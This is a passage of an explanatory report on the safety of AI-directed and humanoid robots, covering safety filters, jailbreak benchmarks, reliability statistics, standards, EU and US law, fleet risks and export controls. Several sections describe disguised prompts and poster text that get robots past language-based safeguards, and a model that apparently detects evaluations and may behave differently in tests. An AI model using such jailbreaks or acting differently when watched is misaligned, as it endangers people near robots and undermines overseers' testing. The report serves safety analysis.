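A safety filter that receives only those quantities can't distinguish a cook from a toddler, so it has to treat the two handovers alike. If it enforces a minimum distance from every person, it blocks every handover. If engineers exempt the person receiving the object, it permits both. Changing the minimum distance doesn't enable the filter to permit one and block the other.

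*What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), Penn Engineering's summary of a paper in *Science Robotics*, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but dangerous onto a hand. A camera could show that difference. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) studies requests whose harm a camera could not show, because the objects and movement look ordinary and only the person's stated reason makes the action harmful.

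The same paper describes an earlier benchmark, HazardArena, which tested VLAs on pairs of tasks that required the same movement, one safe and one unsafe. The VLAs carried out both. A VLA also loses some of its vision-language model's knowledge when it is trained on robot data, and it can ignore an instruction altogether. Adding "keep this away from the child" to the instruction is therefore a weak safeguard, unless another part of the system checks what the robot is about to do.

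Știrile ProTV reports in *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* that researchers have made language-directed robots act harmfully, and that robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of trials in tests by the research group Robocurve.

### 1,500 disguised requests

When DeepMind announced version 2.5, it also published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open set of prompts for testing whether a model resists *jailbreaks*, which are requests worded to get around its rules. According to IT之家's account of the announcement, *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, the prompts disguise unsafe requests across dozens of scenes. The score is the share of these attempts that the model resists.

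UA.News, which cites the technology site Ars Technica, puts the set at 1,500 prompts. It gives a safety rate of 98.8% with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general-purpose model, in charge of the robot's decisions, and 73.5% with ER 2. IT之家 and Infobae describe hundreds of prompts and give higher scores, 99.5% and 82%. Neither version explains the difference, which could come from two ways of scoring or from two selections of prompts. Applied to 1,500 prompts, the two pairs of scores give:

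| | Failures with Argon | Failures with ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower scores (98.8% and 73.5%) | 18 | About 398 |
| Higher scores (99.5% and 82%) | 7 or 8 | 270 |

On either version, Argon is a large improvement. But 1.2% is a failure rate for a fixed list, and someone who wants a robot to do harm can keep trying. If 100 new prompts each had an independent 1.2% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is

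$$1 - 0.988^{100} \approx 70\%.$$

Real attempts are not independent, and most people will never make one. But an attacker needs only one of the 18 prompts that worked, and can reuse it.

A model could also score 100% by refusing every request, so the result means more alongside the model's completion rate on harmless requests. Argon may behave differently in tests, too. The blogger thezvi points out in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon detects evaluations much more often than earlier models did, although it is unclear how much this affects its behaviour.

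Argon's 98.8% score applies only when Argon makes the robot's decisions, so it doesn't apply to a robot that uses ER 2 instead. The model that makes the decisions can change. In DeepMind's pilot at Mercedes-Benz, a Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the work and version 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

Parada describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a DeepMind benchmark from July 2026 that measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Version 2.5 also has a method for steering around hazards while the robot moves. DeepMind reports that this raised safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. Without the starting rates, these percentages don't show how often the robot still does something unsafe. If they are relative gains, the rate near people could have risen from 50% to 72% or from 65% to 93%, and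 a robot at 93% would be far safer than one at 72%.

### An independent test on real arms

Google wrote the ASIMOV tests and reported its own models' scores. *Inspect Robots* (2026) provides an outside check. It connected six general-purpose models to a two-armed robot and gave each model each of four unsafe instructions 20 times, for 480 trials in total. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. The paper does not list the other two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, among those that refused in most trials.

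"Most trials" is a low standard for this task, since 11 refusals out of 20 would meet it. Even a model that refused all 20 times could have a true failure rate as high as 14%. The test also used arms fixed in place and instructions that were fairly obviously harmful. A household robot will more often receive a reasonable instruction that becomes dangerous when something in the room changes, such as when a child walks in while the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil.

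Language models also had trouble respecting physical limits. According to *ARC* (2026), DeepMind's earlier benchmark ASIMOV-2.0 tested whether models could stay within a particular robot's limits while taking account of physics and camera images. Every major model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the limits in at least 30% of cases. Those models are from 2025, and DeepMind reports that ER 2 follows safety constraints better than its previous robotics models.

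### Which layer to guard

The Physical AI Safety Institute, a new organisation that aims to bring more researchers into the field, argues that work on robot safety has focused on narrow tasks where "safe" is easy to define, such as not hitting a worker. It thinks safeguards designed for chatbots may fail on robots, because VLAs are trained differently and sometimes have a different structure. Other writers go further, calling collision avoidance a solved problem and arguing that there are almost no safeguards on the model's decisions.

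HazardArena is good evidence for the concern about decisions, because the VLAs it tested failed on the cases that a physical filter cannot catch. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* reports that ready-made text filters miss most jailbreak attempts on language-directed robots. But the phrase "almost nothing" was out of date by late 2026. *LEASH* (2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot, and proposes safety gates along with a safety policy that different robot systems can share. It also cites tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra acted unsafely and damaged hardware.

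Safety engineers reply that contact hazards are far from solved for a robot that has to balance, and the record supports them. All six injuries from 2025 and 2026 described earlier came from a kick, a fall or a collision, and no published account lists a language model's choice as a cause. Agility's customers still keep its humanoids behind barriers, and every filter in FAITH's push tests failed at least once to keep the robot out of the protected area.

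That record is weaker evidence that the models' decisions are safe. Operators chose the moves for most of the robots in the shows, so a language model had few chances to make a bad decision. The mix of accidents could change if home robots that take spoken instructions become common.

The engineers also argue that large models are too hard to verify. A safety function that stops a machine when a distance falls below a set value has few inputs, so engineers can analyse every way it might fail. A function this simple can earn a reliability rating, as Digit's safety computer did. Nobody can analyse a large model that way, and testing it thoroughly would take too long. Even a perfect score on 1,500 randomly chosen prompts would be compatible with one failure in every 500.

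Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect people nearby and stop the robot if someone gets too close, but Google DeepMind's conditions of use, in *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbid using the model for safety-critical work, including where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the stopping feature in version 1.5 as research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". One reason for doubt is the model's timing. When it has to find the moment at which something happens, its answer is off by 0.96 seconds on average, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. If it detected a person stepping into the robot's path that late, the person could walk another 1.5 metres in the meantime.

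A separate check can cover some decisions as well as collisions. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tests RuleGraph, which checks a language model's plan against rules before the robot acts. On a benchmark of 70 cases, RuleGraph let no unsafe plan through and completed all the safe tasks. Three other methods each let through two to seven attacks. RuleGraph also completed all 40 separate harmless instructions, so its score did not come from refusing everything. With no failures in 70 cases, the true failure rate could still be about 4%.

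Like a physical filter, such a check depends on what the robot perceives. The rule "never carry a knife while a child is in the room" is simple to verify, but applying it requires recognising knives and children.

The Penn researchers and DeepMind both recommend several layers of protection. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail together. If two layers each miss one hazard in 100 and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard about once in 10,000. But if they use the same camera, both can miss a child behind a chair, and the combined rate could stay close to one in 100. An independent layer needs its own sensors as well as its own processor. Some of the most dependable measures need no sensors or processor, such as keeping knives in a drawer that the robot cannot open.

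## Testing, standards and law

Before removing the fence around a humanoid robot, a company might want to show that the robot will have a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours. The most direct evidence would be a long period of operation without one.

### How many hours without a failure

If dangerous failures happen at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

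$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show a rate below one per million hours, the company therefore needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. 1,000 robots would reach that total by working 3,000 hours each, or about a year and a half of full-time shifts. A single failure raises the bound to $4.7/n$, so the company needs 4.7 million hours in total.

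No humanoid maker has published a record close to 3 million hours. Agility's Digits have worked 65,000 hours for customers. Even if none of those hours included a dangerous failure, the true rate could still be 46 per million hours. Boston Dynamics' internal fleet of Spots, which runs 2,000 hours a week, would need almost 29 years to reach 3 million.

The calculation also assumes that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. A retrained policy gives different commands for the same sensor readings, so hours logged under the old policy are evidence about a different controller. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots that each work 170 hours a month, and it sends them a new policy every month. Each version accumulates at most 170,000 hours, so the best possible bound for any version is about 18 failures per million hours, however many years the fleet operates.

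Some evidence may still apply if the new policy behaves almost like the old one, but policies that differ little on average can differ greatly in a rare situation. Evidence about parts that did not change is easier to preserve. If a separate safety computer keeps the same hardware and software through every update, its record remains valid, but that record doesn't cover the software that balances the robot as it sits down.

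### How safety circuits reach one in a million

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines the performance levels used to rate functions such as Digit's protective stop. The last column below shows how long a test would have to run to prove each level by the $3/n$ rule alone.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
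| c | Fewer than 3 in a million | 1 million |
| d | Fewer than 1 in a million | 3 million |
| e | Fewer than 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

Manufacturers don't run such tests. They calculate the rate from the known failure rates of components and from the circuit's design. Take a stop circuit with two channels, either of which can cut the power. Each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, and the circuit tests itself once a day. If the channels fail independently, the rate at which both are out of action on the same day is roughly

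$$\lambda^2 T = (10^{-5})^2 \times 24 = 2.4 \times 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}.$$

If 2% of failures have a cause that disables both channels at once, such as overheating, they add $0.02 \times 10^{-5} = 2 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour. The total is about one dangerous failure in 5 million hours, which is within level d. Nearly all of these failures come from shared causes.

This method doesn't work for a learned policy. A relay fails because it wears out, but a frozen network fails in situations for which training gave it a bad response. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often those situations arise, which can differ greatly between a warehouse and a kitchen. A second computer running a copy of the same policy would make the same mistake at the same moment, so 100% of failures would have a common cause, instead of 2%.

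The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) calls this second kind of problem functional insufficiency, meaning that a system works as designed but performs badly in some situations. Carmakers address it with ISO 21448, a standard that supplements fault analysis. Engineers define the conditions in which the system may operate, look for situations within them that it handles badly, and test those. In Exponent's example, validating a mobile robot for a mapped warehouse aisle, with its usual lighting, floor and traffic, doesn't validate it for the loading dock.

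The robot or its operator also has to notice when the robot leaves the permitted conditions. It is easy to detect that the robot has left a mapped area but hard to detect that a floor is slippery, so someone at the site has to keep the floor dry.

### What simulation can add

Simulation can provide the required hours of testing. At the speed estimated earlier for NVIDIA's training run, one graphics card simulates half an hour of walking every second. One card would need about 69 days to simulate 3 million hours, but 100 cards would need only about 17 hours, so a company could repeat the test for every new policy.

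A simulated test with no failures only puts a bound on the failure rate in the simulator. If loose gears and unusual carpets together cause one dangerous fall per 100,000 hours of real use, a simulator that includes neither will never reproduce those falls, however long it runs.

Simulation is more useful for comparing two versions of a policy in identical situations, and for tests that nobody should stage with a real person, such as a power failure next to a child. It can also be combined with measurements from real robots. An injury from a fall requires a fall, a person within reach and a hard impact, so its rate is

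$$r_{\text{injury}} = r_{\text{fall}} \times P(\text{person within reach}) \times P(\text{hard impact}).$$

Suppose a robot falls once in 400 hours, someone is within reach in 1% of falls, and in half of those the robot hits the person hard. It would then cause 12.5 injuries per million hours. To cause fewer than one, it would have to fall less than once in 5,000 hours. The company can show this with 15,000 hours without a fall, or about a month of work for 100 robots. The share of falls with someone within reach could come from site records, and the share of those that hit the person hard could come from simulated falls.

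Multiplying the numbers is valid only if the 1% applies at the moments when the robot falls. People bump into robots and make them stop suddenly, so falls may be more common when someone is near. If the true share is 10%, the injury rate is ten times as high. The calculation also omits injuries that don't involve a fall, such as a kick from a robot that stays on its feet.

### International standards

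Standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Those most relevant to walking robots are at very different stages:

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots, mainly arms, and their installation | Published; 2025 edition |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | Published in 2014; ISO has since drafted a wider revision for service robots |
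| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots | Working draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO 18646-5 | Test methods for walking by legged service robots | Published in 2026 |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066, which are useful for a humanoid's arms. But the standard is for manipulators, so it doesn't solve the problem of a robot that falls over when it stops.

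ISO's draft standard *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) covers actively balanced robots with legs, wheels or other means of travel. By mid-2026, the committee had begun consulting on the draft. National standards bodies normally have to vote on a fuller draft before publication. A second part, on installing these robots at a workplace, is to follow.

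The draft standard applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover homes, shops or shows. At least five of the six injuries described earlier happened at shows or in other public places, where it would not have applied. The draft also excludes some industrial sites, such as freezers, and any robot whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator.

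A humanoid torso on a broad wheeled base that stays upright without power would come under ISO 26058-1. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* expressly excludes actively balanced machines. Two robots with the same arms and the same controlling model could therefore have to meet different standards if one has a stable base and the other must actively balance.

Tests for walking robots are already available, and iXBT's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes them as the first international standard for assessing legged robots, developed by Chinese specialists. They measure how well a robot moves on flat ground, stairs and slopes and over obstacles, which should make manufacturers' claims easier to compare. But a standard of this kind measures performance and does not set an acceptable injury rate, so a robot can climb stairs well in a test and still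 be dangerous to someone standing below it.

### China's national standards

China's market regulator approved six national standards for humanoid robots in Announcement No. 43 of 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements for the general framework, perception, planning, motion control and handling objects. The sixth covers a simulation platform for testing different companies' robots in the same scenes under the same rules.

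The designation that Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives for the perception standard is GB/T 48317.2—2026. The letters GB mark a national standard and the T marks a recommended one, so a company may sell a humanoid that doesn't comply unless a regulation or contract demands it. Within the standards, some values are requirements that a robot must meet to comply, and others are only advice. Beijing Daily interviewed E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the motion-control part, and reports these figures:

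| Property | Value | Force within the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on the state of the robot's body | At least 200 a second | Required |
| Time to compute whole-body motion | At most 20 ms | Required |
| Joint control cycle | At most 1 ms | Recommended |
| Speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s | Recommended |
| Top stable walking speed, unloaded on flat ground | At least 1 m/s | Required |
| Success at grasping soft or fragile objects with one arm | At least 85% | Required |
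| Accuracy in extracting and combining information | At least 95% | Required |
| Load moved in strength tasks | At least 15 kg | Recommended |

E describes the figures as minimum standards, and several are modest. A policy running at the common rate of 50 times a second would just meet the 20-millisecond requirement. The recommendation for joint control is more demanding, at the top of the typical range for legged robots.

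The newspaper calls the 0.5 m/s limit both a suggested maximum and a safety "red line". The collision model of ISO/TS 15066 offers a rough check. If a rigid 70 kg robot walks into the chest of a person who is standing still, the combined effective mass $\mu$ is 25 kg and the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k} = 0.5 \times \sqrt{25 \times 25{,}000} \approx 400\ \text{N}.$$

This is above the 280 N limit for the chest. The robot would have to move at 0.35 m/s or slower to stay within that limit. A real humanoid bends at the joints and may have padding, so the true force could be lower, but a heavy robot moving at 0.5 m/s could still hit someone hard. A cap on walking speed also doesn't protect people from kicks or falls.

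None of the published figures limits how often a robot may fall or hurt someone. In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid robot standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would include methods for grading robots' abilities, rules for identifying individual robots, and assessments of robots' effect on society.

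On 2 December 2026 the ministry said it would seek public comment on a proposal to develop a mandatory ethics standard. According to Global Times, robots would have to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on and could not encourage users to depend on them emotionally. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. Each robot would carry a unique identifier that nobody can alter, and the standard would define the duties of developers, manufacturers, operators and others.

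The identifier and the list of duties could help after an accident like the one in Urumqi, where it is unclear who was operating the robot. But the reported proposal does not cover safe distances at shows or training for operators. Its privacy rules would require companies to delete data within set time limits, so investigators could lose recordings they need unless the final text makes an exception for accidents.

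The proposal is at an early stage, and the requirements could change before it becomes binding.

### EU law on machines that change

In the EU, a manufacturer must assess a machine against mandatory safety requirements before selling it. From 2027, these requirements are set out in the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* moved the regulation's main starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027. According to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), there is no transitional period, so the old directive covers machines placed on the market up to 19 January.

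A standing humanoid has trouble meeting several of the requirements. A power failure or lost network connection must not create a hazardous situation, and the machine must be stable enough not to overturn or fall in use. The emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. It is allowed to trigger protective movements, so a robot may sit down before its power goes off. If the manufacturer cannot meet a requirement given the state of the art, it must come as close to the requirement's objective as possible.

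Makers of humanoids may need that last provision, but they would have to argue that their machines come close enough. A finished standard would help once the EU had formally listed it as a harmonised standard, because a machine that complies with a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. European committees began adopting the ISO draft for balancing robots in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. The standard is very unlikely to be finished and listed by 20 January 2027.

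The regulation treats a change to a machine differently depending on who planned it and what it does:

- **Updates the manufacturer planned.** The risk assessment before sale has to cover software updates that the manufacturer already foresees, as well as hazards from behaviour that is designed to evolve. A company that intends to send out a new policy every month must consider those policies before it sells the first robot.
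- **Changes the manufacturer did not plan.** These count as a *substantial modification* if they create a new hazard or increase a risk, and if the machine then needs certain new protective measures, such as extra measures to keep it stable. Whoever makes the change must assess the machine's safety again. This could apply to a show company that installs its own kung-fu policy on a robot sold for research.
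- **Learning during use.** The control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time.

The learning rules would be a serious obstacle for the 16-robot fleet described earlier, which received new weights without a published safety test. The operator would have to show that no update could create a hazard. A fixed safety filter might help show this by keeping the robots' movements within limits regardless of the weights.

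Manufacturers must also make it possible to keep records of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Software-based safety systems on self-evolving machines must keep data on their safety decisions for one year. These records would make it easier to find out whether a policy, a sensor or an operator caused an injury. But they cover safety software, and a manufacturer could argue that an ordinary walking policy isn't safety software.

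The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires manufacturers to involve an independent body in assessing six categories of machinery, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The regulation's introductory text excludes software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions.

A frozen network doesn't fit neatly into these descriptions, because it learned its behaviour during training but cannot learn in use. The wording doesn't make clear whether "self-evolving" covers only systems that learn after sale or anything produced by machine learning. Under the narrower reading, a frozen network that detects people and triggers a stop could avoid independent assessment, but under the broader one it would need to be assessed.

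The regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances covered by EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, but it is unclear whether a humanoid sold to fold laundry would count as a household appliance. Companies may show machines that don't comply at trade fairs and demonstrations if a visible sign says so, but they must still protect the people present.

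### Where the AI Act fits in

The EU's AI Act was originally going to apply its detailed rules for high-risk AI directly to safety components in machines. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in July 2026, most of those rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those on risk management, human oversight and reporting of serious incidents.

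| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery leaves the part of the AI Act with directly applicable product rules |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, without the new AI requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses, such as certain biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in other regulated products; deadline for the matching machinery rules to apply |

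European trade unions object to the change. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake, leaving no record of what went wrong. The unions say the safeguards for such a system are now unsettled until August 2028. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but the unions argue that a standard cannot create a protection that the law lacks.

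The delay is the weaker objection, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI in all regulated products to the same date. The rules would not have applied to machinery any sooner if it had stayed where it was. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning machines also start in January 2027. The unions' concern about content is stronger, because nobody yet knows how the Commission will write the new requirements. EUROGIP, a French body that studies workplace risks, also says that the requirements' effectiveness will depend on those details.

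Even a faithful transfer would leave a gap. An AI safety component counts as high-risk under these rules only if the product needs an independent assessment, and it is unclear whether the Machinery Regulation requires one for frozen networks. If it doesn't require one for a robot's person detector, the future AI requirements may not apply to the detector either.

### US workplace rules and product liability

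The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, and no federal agency approves a humanoid before it goes on sale. Workplace safety is mainly the employer's responsibility. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules on guarding machines and isolating their power during maintenance apply.

For other hazards, OSHA can use the *general duty clause* of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. The agency must show that a workplace contained a recognised hazard likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. Voluntary standards can be evidence of both. Once ISO publishes its standard for balancing robots, an American employer who ignores it may find it harder to argue that nobody recognised the danger of a robot falling.

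These rules protect employees. A child kicked at a show, or a homeowner hit by a falling robot, has to rely mainly on consumer protection law and state liability law. Federal law requires makers of consumer products to promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard. The commission can then seek a recall, but this happens after the product is on the market.

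Someone injured by a robot can sue its manufacturer over a faulty part, a dangerous design or an inadequate warning. Workers' compensation replaces most injury claims against employers, so a lawsuit over a warehouse accident is likely to target the robot's maker. In many states, someone who blames the design has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For a robot that thrashes after a fall, the alternative might be soft padding, a sensor that detects people or a reward function that penalizes violent movement more heavily.

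Proving that the alternative would have prevented the injury can be difficult. An expert would need the weights that were running at the time, the sensor log and preferably the simulator to replay the fall with a different policy. If the company has since replaced the weights without keeping a copy, the newer policy may not reproduce the movement.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own update introduces after the sale, and courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective.

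## Risks from large numbers of capable robots

If a manufacturer sends a faulty update to 10,000 robots, all of them will have the fault. Large fleets also create problems because they are hard to recall, useful to armies and valuable to whoever controls them.

### One fault in every robot

Suppose each of those 10,000 robots has a one-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous fault on any given day. If the faults are unrelated, about ten robots fail each day, and more than 25 almost never do. If the faults have a shared cause, no robots fail on most days, but about once every three years all 10,000 fail together. The average is still ten failures a day, but a repair service that can handle 25 robots a day would need more than a year to fix all 10,000.

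Robots in a fleet can share a policy, a server, a login system and the model that directs them. In a 2026 essay announcing Convergent Robotics, a safety research lab for robots and other physical AI, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson describe trials in which text on posters and bags got past robots' language-based safeguards. A poster that gets past one robot's safeguards will probably get past those of other robots running the same model.

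The best evidence of fleet-wide failure comes from self-driving cars, which companies already run by the thousand. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers were stranded on an expressway. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that there were minor collisions but no injuries, and that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops. Each car may have stopped as its designers intended, but so many stopping at once blocked the roads.

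An intruder can also reach many robots through one weakness. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that a software engineer who wanted to steer his own robot vacuum had accidentally gained access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including their live camera feeds. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw in several models of Unitree walking robots that gave intruders complete control and allowed an attack to spread wirelessly from one robot to the next.

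Manufacturers can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few robots first. Suppose 100 robots test it for a day, working ten hours each. If the update causes one dangerous fall per 500 hours, the chance of seeing at least one during the test is $1 - e^{-2} \approx 86\%$. If it causes one per 100,000 hours, the chance is about 1%. Once all 10,000 robots have the update, they work 100,000 hours a day, so even the rarer fault causes about one dangerous fall every day. A staged release also doesn't protect against a server failure or an intruder.

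Shared software makes repairs faster. In April 2026 a Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded road, and regulators estimated that all 3,791 cars with the same software had the defect. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), Waymo restricted the cars and sent them an interim update the same day. A company can also restrict its vehicles before it has a fix. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fault that had led them into closed construction zones at least 13 times.

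### Recalling robots from homes and workplaces

Waymo could act that quickly because it owns its cars. When a manufacturer has sold its machines, a recall may depend on every owner taking action. For example, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Vanderhall Recalls Brawley GTS Electric Recreational Off Highway Vehicles* (2026) describes a recall of 220 electric off-road vehicles whose brakes could lock in mid-air. Owners had to stop driving them and get new firmware through an app or a dealer.

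Robots that have lost their connection, or whose software no longer responds to commands, may need someone to deal with them in person. Alt and colleagues point out that this could mean going to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, which limits how fast anyone can intervene. If 100,000 home robots each needed a technician, 1,000 technicians making eight visits a day would take 12.5 working days to reach them all. Owners could switch most of them off sooner, and a robot that cannot recharge will stop when its battery runs out. But many home robots recharge themselves, and their owners may be away.

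Remote shutdown is faster, but it needs a permanent connection, which Alt and colleagues regard as a security and privacy risk. An emergency channel that can only order robots to sit would be safer than one that can also send other movement commands, although an intruder could still use it to disable the fleet. Some robots might also fall as they sat down. If one humanoid in 1,000 did, an order to 100,000 standing humanoids would cause about 100 falls within a few seconds.

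Regulation can make repairs harder by accident. On 28 July 2026 the United States stopped new models of foreign-made mobile robots from receiving the radio authorisation they need for sale. A fact sheet from the communications regulator, the FCC (2026), cites dependence on foreign supply chains and the risk that someone could use networked robots for spying or take them over remotely. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the government's evidence included remote access to thousands of home robots.

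The ban left existing models on sale, but the regulator's rules would have blocked even security patches for them. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that officials waived this restriction the same day, until at least January 2029, for software updates that protect consumers. The waiver does not cover hardware changes. Because the ban depends on where a robot was made, an American robot with the same security flaw as a banned one could still go on sale.

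### Military and police use

A robot that can carry boxes across rough ground can also carry ammunition or a weapon. Armies can send robots where they would hesitate to send soldiers, which saves lives in bomb disposal but may make force easier to use. The danger grows if one person can direct many robots, or if the robots choose their own targets.

Flying drones are a more immediate concern than walking robots. Perlo, Robey and colleagues note in *Embodied AI* (2025) that armed forces have already deployed AI-controlled drones with lethal intent, while fully autonomous military robots are not yet widely used in combat. Drones don't have to cross rough ground, but legged robots have an advantage inside buildings, on stairs and in tunnels, and they can do jobs that require arms.

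In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman by sending a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to him and detonating an explosive it was carrying. An officer made that decision, but Perlo and colleagues worry about robots that make such judgements themselves. They give the example of a peacekeeping humanoid that treats people differently because of their skin colour and injures a passer-by.

In 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility and Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. The pledge does not bind buyers, who may be able to attach a weapon to a robot and train a new policy so that it can carry the weapon.

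### China's export licences

From 29 December 2026 Chinese exporters will need a licence to sell certain legged robots abroad. The official notice, Announcement No. 63 of 2026, appears in full in IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026). Any one of these properties is enough to require a licence:

| Property | Robots with feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | At least 80 kg at rated load with batteries, or 65 kg without | Same |
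| Operating temperature | Stable at 55 °C or above, or at −30 °C or below | Same |
| Communication | Radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
| Range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Longest jump | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
| Highest climb | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

One- and two-legged robots are exempt from licensing unless they can be joined together into a controlled robot. Most humanoids therefore need no licence, however capable they are. Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres at an average of 42 km/h, more than twice the limit for robots with feet, but it would be exempt because it has only two legs.

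The rules for joints are narrow too. A joint needs a licence only if its maker designed it specifically for a controlled robot and it exceeds both 200 N·m of torque and 100 N·m per kilogram. A 360 N·m joint would therefore need a licence only if it weighed less than 3.6 kg.

The rules on software and technology are much broader, because they apply to products designed for any type of legged robot, including humanoids. They cover operating systems, simulators, systems for collecting data and training models, and platforms that connect robots to the cloud. The ten controlled technologies include dexterous hands, navigation, movement control and the coordination of robot swarms. Movement control for basic research is exempt. A company could therefore export a humanoid without a licence but need one for the system that trains its policy. The notice does not explain how it applies to software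 already installed on an exempt robot, or to later updates.

China's commerce ministry says the controlled items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that the licences protect national security and help prevent proliferation. It promises to approve applications that follow the rules. These reasons make the exemption for humanoids harder to explain. HeadTopics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* attributes it to their limited military potential. However, Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026) reports that the Chinese military expert Song Zhongping says humanoids could handle battlefield logistics or become lethal weapons after modification.

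HeadTopics also reports a commercial explanation from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks China wants to keep selling ordinary robots while controlling its best machines, components and software. The technology analyst Rui Ma expects the effect to be limited because many of Unitree's four-legged robots are small research models. But a light robot isn't exempt if it can jump 60 cm.

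The FCC's ban does not apply to the federal government, but a defence bill that the US House of Representatives passed in July 2026 would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

### Robots that build robots

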